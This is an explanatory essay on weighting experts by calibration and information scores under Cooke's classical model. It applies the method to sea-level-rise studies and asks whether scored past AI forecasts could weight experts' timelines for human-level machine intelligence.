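For every question, an expert gives her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible values into four intervals. If her probabilities are right, 5% of the true values should fall below her 5% quantile, 45% between her 5% and 50% quantiles, 45% between her 50% and 95% quantiles, and 5% above her 95% quantile.

The analyst counts how many true values fell in each interval and converts the counts to shares, *s*₁ to *s*₄. The relative information measures how far these shares are from the expected ones:

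*I* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)

It is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The analyst multiplies the sum by 2*M*, where *M* is the number of seed questions. For a perfectly calibrated expert and independent questions, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A score of 1 is the best, and a score near 0 means that bad luck is an implausible explanation for the mismatch. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) emphasizes that the analyst uses this probability to grade experts, not to reject them as false hypotheses.

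Statistical accuracy alone would be too kind to vague experts. If someone's ranges are so wide that all 20 true values fall inside them, ten in each half, she still scores 0.24. The analyst therefore also calculates an information score, which rewards concentrated forecasts. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's range and the true value, and extends it by 10% at both ends. For percentages, the interval can simply run from 0 to 100. The expert's three quantiles cut this interval into four pieces. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the pieces' shares of its length, her information score for the question is:

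0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄)

An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 divides the scale into pieces of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and scores 0.55. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 divides it into pieces of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and scores 1.15, about twice as much for half the range. The analyst averages these scores over all the seed questions.

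Neither score measures how far an expert's best estimate was from the truth. Colson and Cooke explain that seed questions often have different units, and an error in a bacterial count can't sensibly be added to an error in micrograms of nitrogen per liter. Exactly right medians can therefore lower an expert's score. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same 90% ranges for ten questions. One of them also gave exactly the right median for four questions, and scored 0.39 against the other's 0.83. The analyst counts a true value that equals the median as falling in the lower half, so the exact answers left too few true values in the upper half.

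### Two experts on 20 seed questions

Suppose that two invented experts, Greta and Hugo, answer 20 seed questions. The true values fall in their intervals as follows:

| | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Greta | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Hugo | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Greta's shares match the expected ones exactly, so her relative information is zero and her statistical accuracy is 1. An exact match requires at least 20 questions, because 5% of any smaller number is not a whole number.

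Hugo's 90% ranges missed eight of the 20 true values, when he should have expected to miss two. His shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. His relative information is therefore:

2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45) = 0.555 − 0.243 = 0.311

Multiplying by 2 × 20 gives 12.4. Hugo's statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least this large, which is about 0.006.

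An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Suppose that Greta's average information score is 0.55 and that Hugo, whose ranges are half as wide, scores 1.15:

| | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 98.8% |
| Hugo | 0.006 | 1.15 | 0.007 | 1.2% |

Hugo's information score is twice Greta's, but that doesn't make up for a statistical accuracy 167 times lower. Such results are typical because statistical accuracy often differs between experts by factors of thousands or more, while information rarely differs by more than a factor of a few.

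The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for each question of interest. If Greta gives a 20% chance that some quantity will stay below 100, and Hugo gives 60%, the weighted average is 20.5%. With equal weights it would be 40%.

Finally, experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight, so with a cutoff of 0.05 or 0.01, Greta would get all of it. In theory, some cutoff is necessary to ensure that experts maximize their long-run expected weight only by stating what they believe, but there is no theoretical rule for how high it should be. Analysts often try every possibility, removing the least accurate expert, then the next, and so on. Each time, they score the combined forecast on the seed questions as if it came from a single expert, and they keep the cutoff that gives the highest product of the two scores. A common variant uses the information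 score for each question instead of the average, so an expert gets more weight on questions where she is more certain.

### Tests against equal weights

The case for testing experts is strong. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 later studies were statistically accurate. Combined forecasts do much better. Of 222 combinations from 74 studies, only 6.7% scored below 0.05. A third of these combinations weighted the experts equally.

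It is harder to show that performance weights are better than equal ones. Performance weights produced the better combined score in 32 of the 33 later studies, but the analysts used the same seed questions to set and test the weights. A fair test requires questions that did not affect the weights. The questions of interest would be ideal, but analysts rarely learn the answers. Researchers therefore divide the seed questions, calculate weights from one part and score the combined forecast on the other.

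The most thorough test, by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, used 62 studies. They tried every way of dividing each study's seed questions into one set for weighting the experts and another for testing those weights. A study with ten seed questions has 1,022 such divisions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of the studies. Colson and Cooke applied corrected versions of the same programs to 33 later studies. They focused on divisions that used 80% of the questions to set the weights, since these weights are relatively stable and closest to the ones an analyst would use. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would occur about once in a thousand times.

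The first such test, by Robert Clemen, had been less favorable to performance weights. He removed one question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and scored the forecast for the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended his approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant difference in 40.

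| Test | Comparisons | Performance weights better |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, removing one question at a time | 14 studies | 9 (64%) |
| Cooke, using each half to predict the other | 26 halves, from 13 panels | 20 (77%) |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all divisions | 62 studies | 45 (73%) |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% to set the weights | 33 studies | 26 (79%) |

Colson and Cooke argue that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses are four times as likely under the first expert's forecast, so she gets four times the weight and the combined forecast for tails falls to 32%. The analyst then tests this forecast on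 the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%. Over ten tosses, the combination looks about 100 times worse than it should.

The example shows that the bias exists but not how large it was in Clemen's studies. Later tests deserve more trust because they don't rely on single questions, but they aren't entirely independent, because Cooke invented the model and took part in two of the four comparisons. Eggstaff's programs contained minor errors, which Colson and Cooke fixed without recalculating the original results. Eggstaff's team also split some large studies into several parts with the same experts. When Colson and Cooke excluded these parts and any overlap with their own data, performance weights still did better in 31 of 40 older studies.

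### How large the improvement is

In the 33 later studies, the combined score with performance weights was 1.44 times the score with equal weights (geometric mean, using the 80% divisions), with ratios ranging from 0.44 to 7.5. The average was 3.36 when the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, so most of the apparent advantage disappeared on new questions.

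The remaining advantage comes entirely from narrower ranges. On new questions, performance-weighted forecasts had about 75% of the statistical accuracy (calibration) of equally weighted ones but twice the information, which means their ranges were roughly half as wide. Colson and Cooke regard the loss of accuracy as small, because individual experts' scores differ by factors of thousands. That view is reasonable for most purposes, but somebody who needs to know how bad things could get may prefer the wider range, since a mistakenly narrow one could have serious consequences.

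Performance weights also seem to improve single best estimates. In Eggstaff's test, the median with performance weights was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions, though most of these predictions reuse the same few hundred true values, so their number adds little certainty. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data on 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Averaging the experts' distributions and taking the median of the result improved on a simple average of their medians by 46% with equal weights and by 65% with performance weights. An analyst can therefore get most of the improvement without any seed questions, by asking experts for distributions and averaging them with equal weights.

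### Few questions, and questions about something else

Most studies use about ten seed questions, too few to measure calibration precisely. If Hugo had missed the same proportion of ten true values, with hits of 2, 3, 3 and 2, his statistical accuracy would have been 0.10 instead of 0.006, enough to pass a cutoff of 0.05. Greta could have scored at most 0.83, with hits of 1, 4, 4 and 1. With those scores, Hugo's weight would have been about 20% instead of 1%. If one more true value had then fallen just below Greta's range instead of just inside it, her score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31.

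Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for studies with up to 35 questions of interest and at least a one-day workshop. They also show that the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation with ten questions, and they advise against taking the exact scores too seriously. They consider experts who score 0.83 and 0.39 both well calibrated, but if these experts had equal information scores, their weights would be 68% and 32%. The scores are much better for identifying very overconfident experts than for ranking good ones.

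A larger worry is whether seed questions test the right skill. Hald and colleagues asked their panels on microbes what share of one region's vegetables was imported. Someone could estimate this well and still know little about how people catch norovirus. Defenders of the model reply that seed questions mainly test whether an expert knows how uncertain she is, rather than her factual knowledge, and that this skill could carry over from one question in her field to another.

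The tests by Eggstaff and by Colson and Cooke partly support that reply, since weights from some seed questions improved forecasts for others. But both sets of questions came from the same questionnaire, and analysts had chosen them because the answers were available, so the tests cannot show that the weights improve answers to the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane themselves write that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighboring fields. They also cite two studies in which people who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

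### Reliance on one or two experts

The optimal cutoff often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 14 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the combination with optimized weights has exactly the same scores as the best single expert, which suggests that this expert received all the weight. The result would then be one person's opinion, even if the panel had nine or 14 experts.

Hanea and Nane reply that an expert with no weight has still contributed. Her answers help set the interval for each question, and often the experts with weight have already expressed what she knows. The analyst can also check how much the result depends on any one person by removing the experts one at a time. In a study of ice sheets, only experts 1 and 7 received weight, and removing either of them hardly changed the combined forecast's accuracy. Removing expert 3, who had no weight, lowered the accuracy from 0.7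 to 0.3. Hanea and Nane present this as evidence of expert 3's value, but it could equally count against the method, since the forecast's accuracy depended heavily on someone whose opinion the method was supposed to ignore.

A better defense is that the analyst can lower the cutoff, as a later study of the same ice sheets did. This usually reduces accuracy only slightly and includes more experts' views.

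### The 2013 ice sheet study

Forecasting how fast the polar ice sheets will melt is the closest parallel to long-range technology forecasting. In both cases, the outcome is decades away, existing models can't settle it, and the most extreme outcomes matter most. Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, invited 26 leading experts in 2010. Fourteen answered, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012. They estimated how fast the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets would each be raising the sea level in 2100.

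Using performance weights, Bamber and Aspinall obtained a median rate of 5.4 millimeters a year for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise. They assumed that the rate would rise linearly from 0.9 millimeters a year, and concluded that the ice sheets would raise sea level by 29 centimeters between 2010 and 2100, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 centimeters.

The article mentions only four seed questions, and Bamber and Aspinall write that more would have been desirable. With four questions, an expert whose 90% ranges missed two of the true values could still score 0.25, if one value fell in each of her four intervals. Colson and Cooke, however, list ten experts and 11 seed questions for the ice sheet study in their data. They may have counted answers for each ice sheet separately. In their test on new questions, performance weights scored only 88% as high as equal weights.

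The choice of weights clearly affected one result, the experts' estimate of the probability that the recent loss of ice was part of a long-term trend rather than natural variation. The equally weighted average was about 60% in both 2010 and 2012, while the performance-weighted average rose from 34% to 50%. Someone who saw only the performance-weighted result would think that expert opinion had shifted substantially, although the panel as a whole had hardly moved.

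### The exchange with de Vries and van de Wal

De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, reanalyzed the 2013 answers. They objected that the weighted average hid wide disagreement among the experts about how fast Antarctica could lose ice. For both Antarctic ice sheets, the weighted upper estimate was far above the median expert's and outside the middle half of the experts' estimates, because a few experts with very high estimates happened to receive high weights.

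De Vries and van de Wal also showed that the 84 cm estimate depended on assumptions that no expert had been asked about. To add up the ice sheets' contributions, Bamber and Aspinall had fitted a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail, to each set of three quantiles. Such a curve needs a lowest possible value. When De Vries and van de Wal used the value that made each curve pass exactly through all three quantiles, the 95% quantile for 2100 rose from 84 cm to 117 cm. When they instead set the lowest value to −3 millimeters a year for every ice sheet, it fell to 70 cm.

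Their alternative gave all experts equal weight and kept track of the disagreement. They fitted a curve to the spread of the experts' answers for each quantile, drew from these curves thousands of times and calculated the sea level each time. The median result for the 95% quantile was 53 cm, and the middle half of results ran from 38 to 77 cm.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, first corrected de Vries and van de Wal's statement that the weights involved the experts' ratings of their own expertise. The questionnaire had asked for these ratings, but the analysis had not used them.

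Their main reply was that the alternative amounts to averaging the experts' quantiles, which makes forecasts overconfident. Suppose one expert's quantiles are 10, 15 and 20 and another's are 80, 85 and 90. The averages are 45, 50 and 55, a range that contains only values both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions instead gives a 90% range from about 11 to 89, which covers most of both experts' ranges. In 18 of the 33 later studies, forecasts made by averaging quantiles failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level.

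This is a strong argument against averaging quantiles, but it only partly applies to de Vries and van de Wal, who reported a range of results for each quantile rather than a single average. The range widens where the experts disagree. But the 53 cm figure from their paper, taken alone, has the weakness that Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke describe.

Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke reply that "level of consensus" has no clear definition, and that climate scientists also give less weight to models that reproduce the past poorly. Both points are fair, but they do not answer the complaint about disagreement, because performance weights are a way to get the best forecast and do not measure how far experts agree. On the curves, Bamber and his colleagues explain that their software did not require them to choose a lowest value, and accept that other choices are possible. The upper end of the forecast therefore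 remains sensitive to a choice that the seed questions did not test.

### The 2019 ice sheet study

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. They held two workshops in early 2018, with 13 experts in the United States and nine in Britain. Only nine invitees did not take part. The researchers asked 16 seed questions and excluded one expert from each workshop for misunderstanding the task. Lorenz and Fritz later repeated this study with language models.

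The remaining 20 experts had statistical accuracy scores between 0.00000001 and 0.52. The optimal cutoff would have kept only two. To represent more views, the researchers lowered the cutoff to 0.01, which kept eight. According to Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues' supplement to the study, this barely reduced the combined score, from 0.49 to 0.48. The same two experts still had 58% of the weight (30% and 28%), and the other six had between 3% and 11% each.

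The supplement gives results for several sets of experts and weights. The following table shows how many centimeters the ice sheets would add to the sea level by 2100 under two levels of global warming:

| Experts and weights | 2 °C: mean | 2 °C: 5%, 50%, 95% | 5 °C: mean | 5 °C: 5%, 50%, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20, equal weights* | 34 | −2, 31, 78 | 86 | 12, 81, 177 |
| Eight above the cutoff, equal weights | 25 | −5, 17, 75 | 63 | −1, 46, 179 |
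| The same eight, performance weights | 24 | −5, 18, 73 | 59 | −1, 43, 170 |
| Best two, performance weights* | 27 | −3, 24, 64 | 56 | 1, 51, 130 |

(The rows with an asterisk assume that the ice sheets and the processes affecting them vary independently, while the others use the experts' judgments of how they are related. The published forecasts, with medians of 26 and 51 cm and 95% quantiles of 81 and 178 cm, are the third row plus about 8 cm for ice loss continuing at the rate of 2000 to 2010.)

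The means are the safest comparison because they do not depend on whether the ice sheets vary independently. At 5 °C, excluding the 12 least accurate experts lowers the mean from 86 to 63 cm, and weighting the remaining eight by performance lowers it only slightly further, to 59 cm. Nearly all of the method's effect therefore comes from excluding experts rather than from the exact weights. The figures also imply that the 12 excluded experts expected an average of about 100 cm.

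Whether excluding them improved the forecast depends on whether the seed questions measured something relevant to 2100. The researchers sent participants an example from the earlier study, which asked how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–2010. An expert who gives far too narrow a range for Iceland may well do the same for Antarctica, but it is less obvious that her central estimate for Antarctica is too high.

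The study also has strengths that the 2013 one lacked. The weighted forecast hardly changed when the researchers removed any single seed question. The two workshops, which had different members, reached similar results. With optimized weights, the median at 5 °C was 48 cm for the American panel and 42 cm for the European one.

### When performance weights have worked

The advantage of performance weights depends more on how accurate the best experts are than on the size of the panel. Colson and Cooke found no relationship between this advantage on new questions and the number of experts, or the number of seed questions, which ranged from 7 to 17 in these studies. The clearest relationship was with the statistical accuracy of the best expert. When that was above 0.05, performance weights scored on average 1.54 times as high as equal weights, and otherwise only 1.14 times. A second accurate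 expert also increased the advantage.

The successful studies also asked experts for quantiles of continuous quantities, such as a number of cases or a rate of melting, and their seed questions had the same form as the questions of interest. Cooke proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but analysts have seldom used it, and Hanea and Nane warn that it requires many more seed questions. They also advise against mixing the two kinds of question in one study.

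The seed questions came from the experts' own field or one close to it, and the experts could not look up the answers. Ten such questions have often been enough to identify badly overconfident experts, though 15 or 20 are safer. With that many, an analyst can also test performance weights against equal weights on some of the questions before choosing between them. Colson and Cooke suggest that equal weights may be preferable when performance weights do better only on the questions used to set them.

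All the evidence that the weights work comes from questions whose answers analysts already had or obtained soon afterwards. No study has yet compared weighted and unweighted expert forecasts with the outcome of a question that took decades to resolve.

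## How past AI forecasts turned out and whether they can be used to weight experts

Nobody can yet score a forecast that HLMI will arrive by 2047, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI can now be checked. An analyst could use them as seed questions and give more weight to the experts who did best. This would improve a timeline estimate only if the scores measured skill at long-range forecasting rather than luck or general optimism.

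### The record by group

Since 2025, most checkable forecasts of what AI models can do have been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an example from LEAP that uses LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

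The result is less precise than it looks, because GPT-5.2 solved five problems from a set of only 15. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, which may come from a different set of problems. With either score, the forecast for 2026 was much too low.

Other forecasts, which come from Todd and from the Forecasting Research Institute, erred in the same direction:

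| Who made the forecast | What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI, December 2024) | When AI will solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 | 2026 |
| LEAP experts (spring 2026) | METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |
| LEAP superforecasters (spring 2026) | The same | 3.5 hours | The same |
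| Superforecasters | Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

(The time horizon is the length of the software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert.)

The experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were about equally accurate on near-term questions. However, both groups underestimated AI progress on all three of the benchmarks that the Forecasting Research Institute lists (math, general knowledge and reading comprehension).

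Company leaders did better. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. He also ranks *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. However, it predicted that the largest AI company's annualized revenue would be $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

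Most of the forecasts Todd chose to review concern benchmarks and revenue, which have grown unusually fast. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have had large effects on economic growth or employment by now. The record therefore supports the claim that experts underestimated what AI models could do and how much AI companies would earn, but not that they underestimated every effect of AI.

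### A survey of people with short timelines

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analyzed the results. AI Digest recruited most of the participants through social media and its newsletter. The participants expected HLMI far sooner than ESPAI respondents did, with half expecting it by 2030.

| | Start of survey period | Median forecast | Outcome |
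|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, difficult math | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
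| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, though the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The revenue forecast was only about half of the true figure, partly because the question used an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the true starting point was $6.4 billion, but tripling even that would have given only $19.2 billion.

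The participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The median forecasts score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to conclude that the participants lacked skill, but they did worse here than on the benchmarks.

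### ESPAI's milestones

ESPAI would be a natural source of seed questions, because in it AI researchers estimate when each of 39 tasks will be feasible. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents in 2023 gave several tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment processing site and fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for a particular purpose).

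There is no agreed test of when a task has become "feasible". For example, RE-Bench includes fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, and by the end of 2025 the best AI's average score had beaten the human baseline. One analyst could conclude that AI can now fine-tune language models. Another could object that the average covered only five of RE-Bench's seven problems, that it does not show success on any particular problem, or that GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

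Even with agreed tests, ESPAI could not provide weights for individual experts, because each respondent in 2023 gave only three or four task estimates on average (about 250 per task). Scoring the survey as a whole would be easier, but it would require more than a median date. An analyst scoring the math forecast would need the probability that respondents gave to a solution by 2026, which could have been 1% or 20% with the same median of 2054.

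### Scoring the Millennium Prize question

Even a carefully written seed question can be hard to score, as LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems shows. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of the problems, or substantially helping to solve it, by the end of 2027, with 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

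That looks like a "yes" for all three dates, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* specifies that the answer is "no" without credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that the Clay Institute considers a problem solved only if at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the solution. It therefore could not recognize a solution from September 2026 before September 2028. Unless it reports the solution earlier in some less formal way, the 2027 question will resolve as "no".

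The following table gives Brier scores for the 2027 forecasts under both interpretations. The quartiles and the top tenth come from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025):

| | Chance by end of 2027 | Score if the answer is "yes" | Score if the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayland | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Lower quartile of experts | 3% | 0.94 | 0.0009 |
| Todd | 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| Median expert | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
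| Upper quartile of experts | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Start of the top tenth of experts | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The two interpretations produce opposite rankings. Under LEAP's rules, the best scores will go to people who doubted AI's mathematical ability and to those who had read the Clay Institute's rules. Mayland, who is in the second group, gave 40% for 2030, twice the median expert's estimate, and 80% for 2040. Scoring everyone as if the answer were "yes" would be unfair to him, because he answered the question LEAP asked. Many others with low forecasts also mentioned the two-year rule.

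The 2030 question has the same problem. If the Clay Institute recognizes the solution by the end of that year, the median expert will score 0.64 and the upper quartile, at 50%, will score 0.25. But the institute took more than seven years to award its only prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture. At that pace it would recognize the new solution around 2033, and the 2030 question would also resolve as "no". By 2040, the answer should be "yes" under either interpretation. The upper quartile, 81%, would then score 0.04, the median 0.16 and the lower quartile, 30%, 0.49. An analyst should not count the three dates as three seed questions, since they all concern the same event.

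A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish its proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030. To measure foresight about AI, LEAP could have asked separately when AI would produce a correct proof and when the Clay Institute would accept it.

Even with perfect wording, this one event couldn't show which experts are calibrated, because events that a calibrated expert gives a 10% chance still happen about 10% of the time.

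### Ten benchmarks may be one question

Using many seed questions normally reduces the role of luck, but it helps less with AI benchmarks because their scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI notes that results on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate with those on the other three benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying level of ability.

Todd's account of his own errors suggests how this happens. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast values about halfway between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low on several questions for the same reason.

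The formula for the effective number of experts also applies to questions. Ten questions whose results have a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent questions, and at a correlation of 0.9 they are worth 1.1.

Treating related outcomes as independent can greatly distort the weights. Suppose Lena gives a 60% chance that the faster trend will continue, and Marek gives 20%. Both believe that ten benchmarks will all reach high scores if it continues and that none will otherwise. The trend continues. If the analyst weights people by the probability they gave to what happened, Lena should get three times Marek's weight. Counting the benchmarks as ten independent successes would instead give her 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times his weight, even though they disagreed only about whether one trend would continue.

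The classical model's test of statistical accuracy has the same weakness, since it assumes independent questions. In the extreme case, ten outcomes are so closely linked that they always fall in the same one of an expert's four intervals. Her best possible result is then for all ten to fall between her 5% and 50% quantiles, or all ten between her 50% and 95% quantiles. Either result would give her a statistical accuracy of about 0.001, below the usual cutoffs of 0.01 and 0.05, so even a perfectly calibrated expert would fail every time. Real benchmarks are not this closely linked, but the test would still be too harsh on anyone who misjudged the common trend.

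An analyst could reduce the problem by choosing one benchmark from each closely related group and adding questions on other subjects. LEAP has included questions about self-driving taxis, electricity use, drug sales and hiring, which also depend on regulators, builders and customers. The analyst could also subtract each expert's average error before scoring her. The score would then test whether she knows which abilities will improve fastest, but not whether she expects the right overall speed, which matters more for timelines.

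### Whether accurate forecasters have different timelines

Weighting experts by accuracy changes their average forecast date only if accurate experts forecast different dates from the rest. The change equals the correlation between weights and dates, multiplied by the standard deviation of the dates and by the ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their average. If the dates have a standard deviation of 20 years and that ratio is about 1, a correlation of 0.2 would move the average date by about four years.

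So far, the correlation between forecasting accuracy and expected HLMI dates appears to be weak. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Weighting respondents by their accuracy in that survey would hardly have changed their combined HLMI date.

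*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) reports a similar result for members of the public whose past accuracy was known from other studies. Across LEAP's questions, the correlations between past accuracy and the forecasts ranged from −0.2 to 0.27. This evidence is less relevant to experts, whose accuracy may relate differently to their forecasts.

Accuracy at forecasting benchmark results may also fail to capture what people with different timelines disagree about. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that timelines are several decades long. An important difference between them is how strongly they think benchmark progress indicates progress toward HLMI, so both could forecast every benchmark perfectly and still disagree about timelines by decades.

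A good forecasting record in one field may not carry over to another. Most of LEAP's superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2% in geopolitical tournaments, yet superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. An analyst who had used geopolitical records to weight AI forecasts would therefore have favored the less accurate group. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly". He reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters, both human and AI, saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, though he notes that some experts do not think there is anything to explain.

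It is even less certain that skill carries over from one year to several decades. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raises this issue about ForecastBench, a test that compares human and AI forecasters. The questions resolved so far are mostly short-range and have plenty of data, while the longer-range questions are still open. Good Judgment, which certifies superforecasters, has an interest in how people interpret the test, but its point applies equally to LEAP. Accuracy can also differ between subjects over the same period, as it did for the AI Digest participants, who did well on benchmarks and much worse on revenue in one year.

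### The case for using the scores

Equal weights also have a drawback. If an expert's ranges have repeatedly missed the true values on varied questions, there is no good reason to give her range for HLMI as much weight as a calibrated colleague's. In other fields, seed questions have worked well for identifying badly overconfident experts, and nothing suggests that AI experts are less prone to overconfidence.

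Rewarding optimism is also partly justified. Whether the recent trend continues is relevant to when HLMI arrives, and Lena understood that trend better than Marek did. She deserves somewhat more weight, and three times as much is defensible in that example, but counting her one correct judgment as ten would be a mistake.

LEAP could supply far better data than any earlier survey. It asks five or six questions a month, which would total about 200 over three years, and collects quantiles for many of them. The same people answer every month, so each can build up a track record. LEAP pays experts up to $2,000 a year, which gives them a reason to keep participating. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it is eager to learn which forecasters were most accurate and what they believe about other topics.

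The institute could test weights before relying on them by calculating them from questions that resolved in 2026, applying them to questions that resolve in 2027 and 2028, and comparing the result with equal weights. To avoid counting one trend many times, it should keep related questions together when it divides them. Weights that fail this test are unlikely to help with 2050, and a pass would show only that accuracy lasts for a year or two.

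Recent scores should probably count for more than old ones, because forecasters learn. Todd says that in early 2025 he gave too little weight to the faster trend and did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of the year he had corrected both mistakes and his forecasts had become more accurate, so a weight based only on his early forecasts would now be too low.

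### Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose an expert believes that an event has a probability of *q* but reports *p*. Her expected score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on her report, so she gets the lowest expected score by reporting *p* = *q*. This incentive can disappear if only the top forecasters win large prizes, because an extreme forecast then gives her a better chance of finishing first.

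Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a forecast of HLMI by 2050 until HLMI arrives or 2050 passes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) lists several methods that instead compare an expert's answers with other people's. LEAP used none of these methods to resolve questions in its first three surveys, and the Forecasting Research Institute has been running experiments to choose one.

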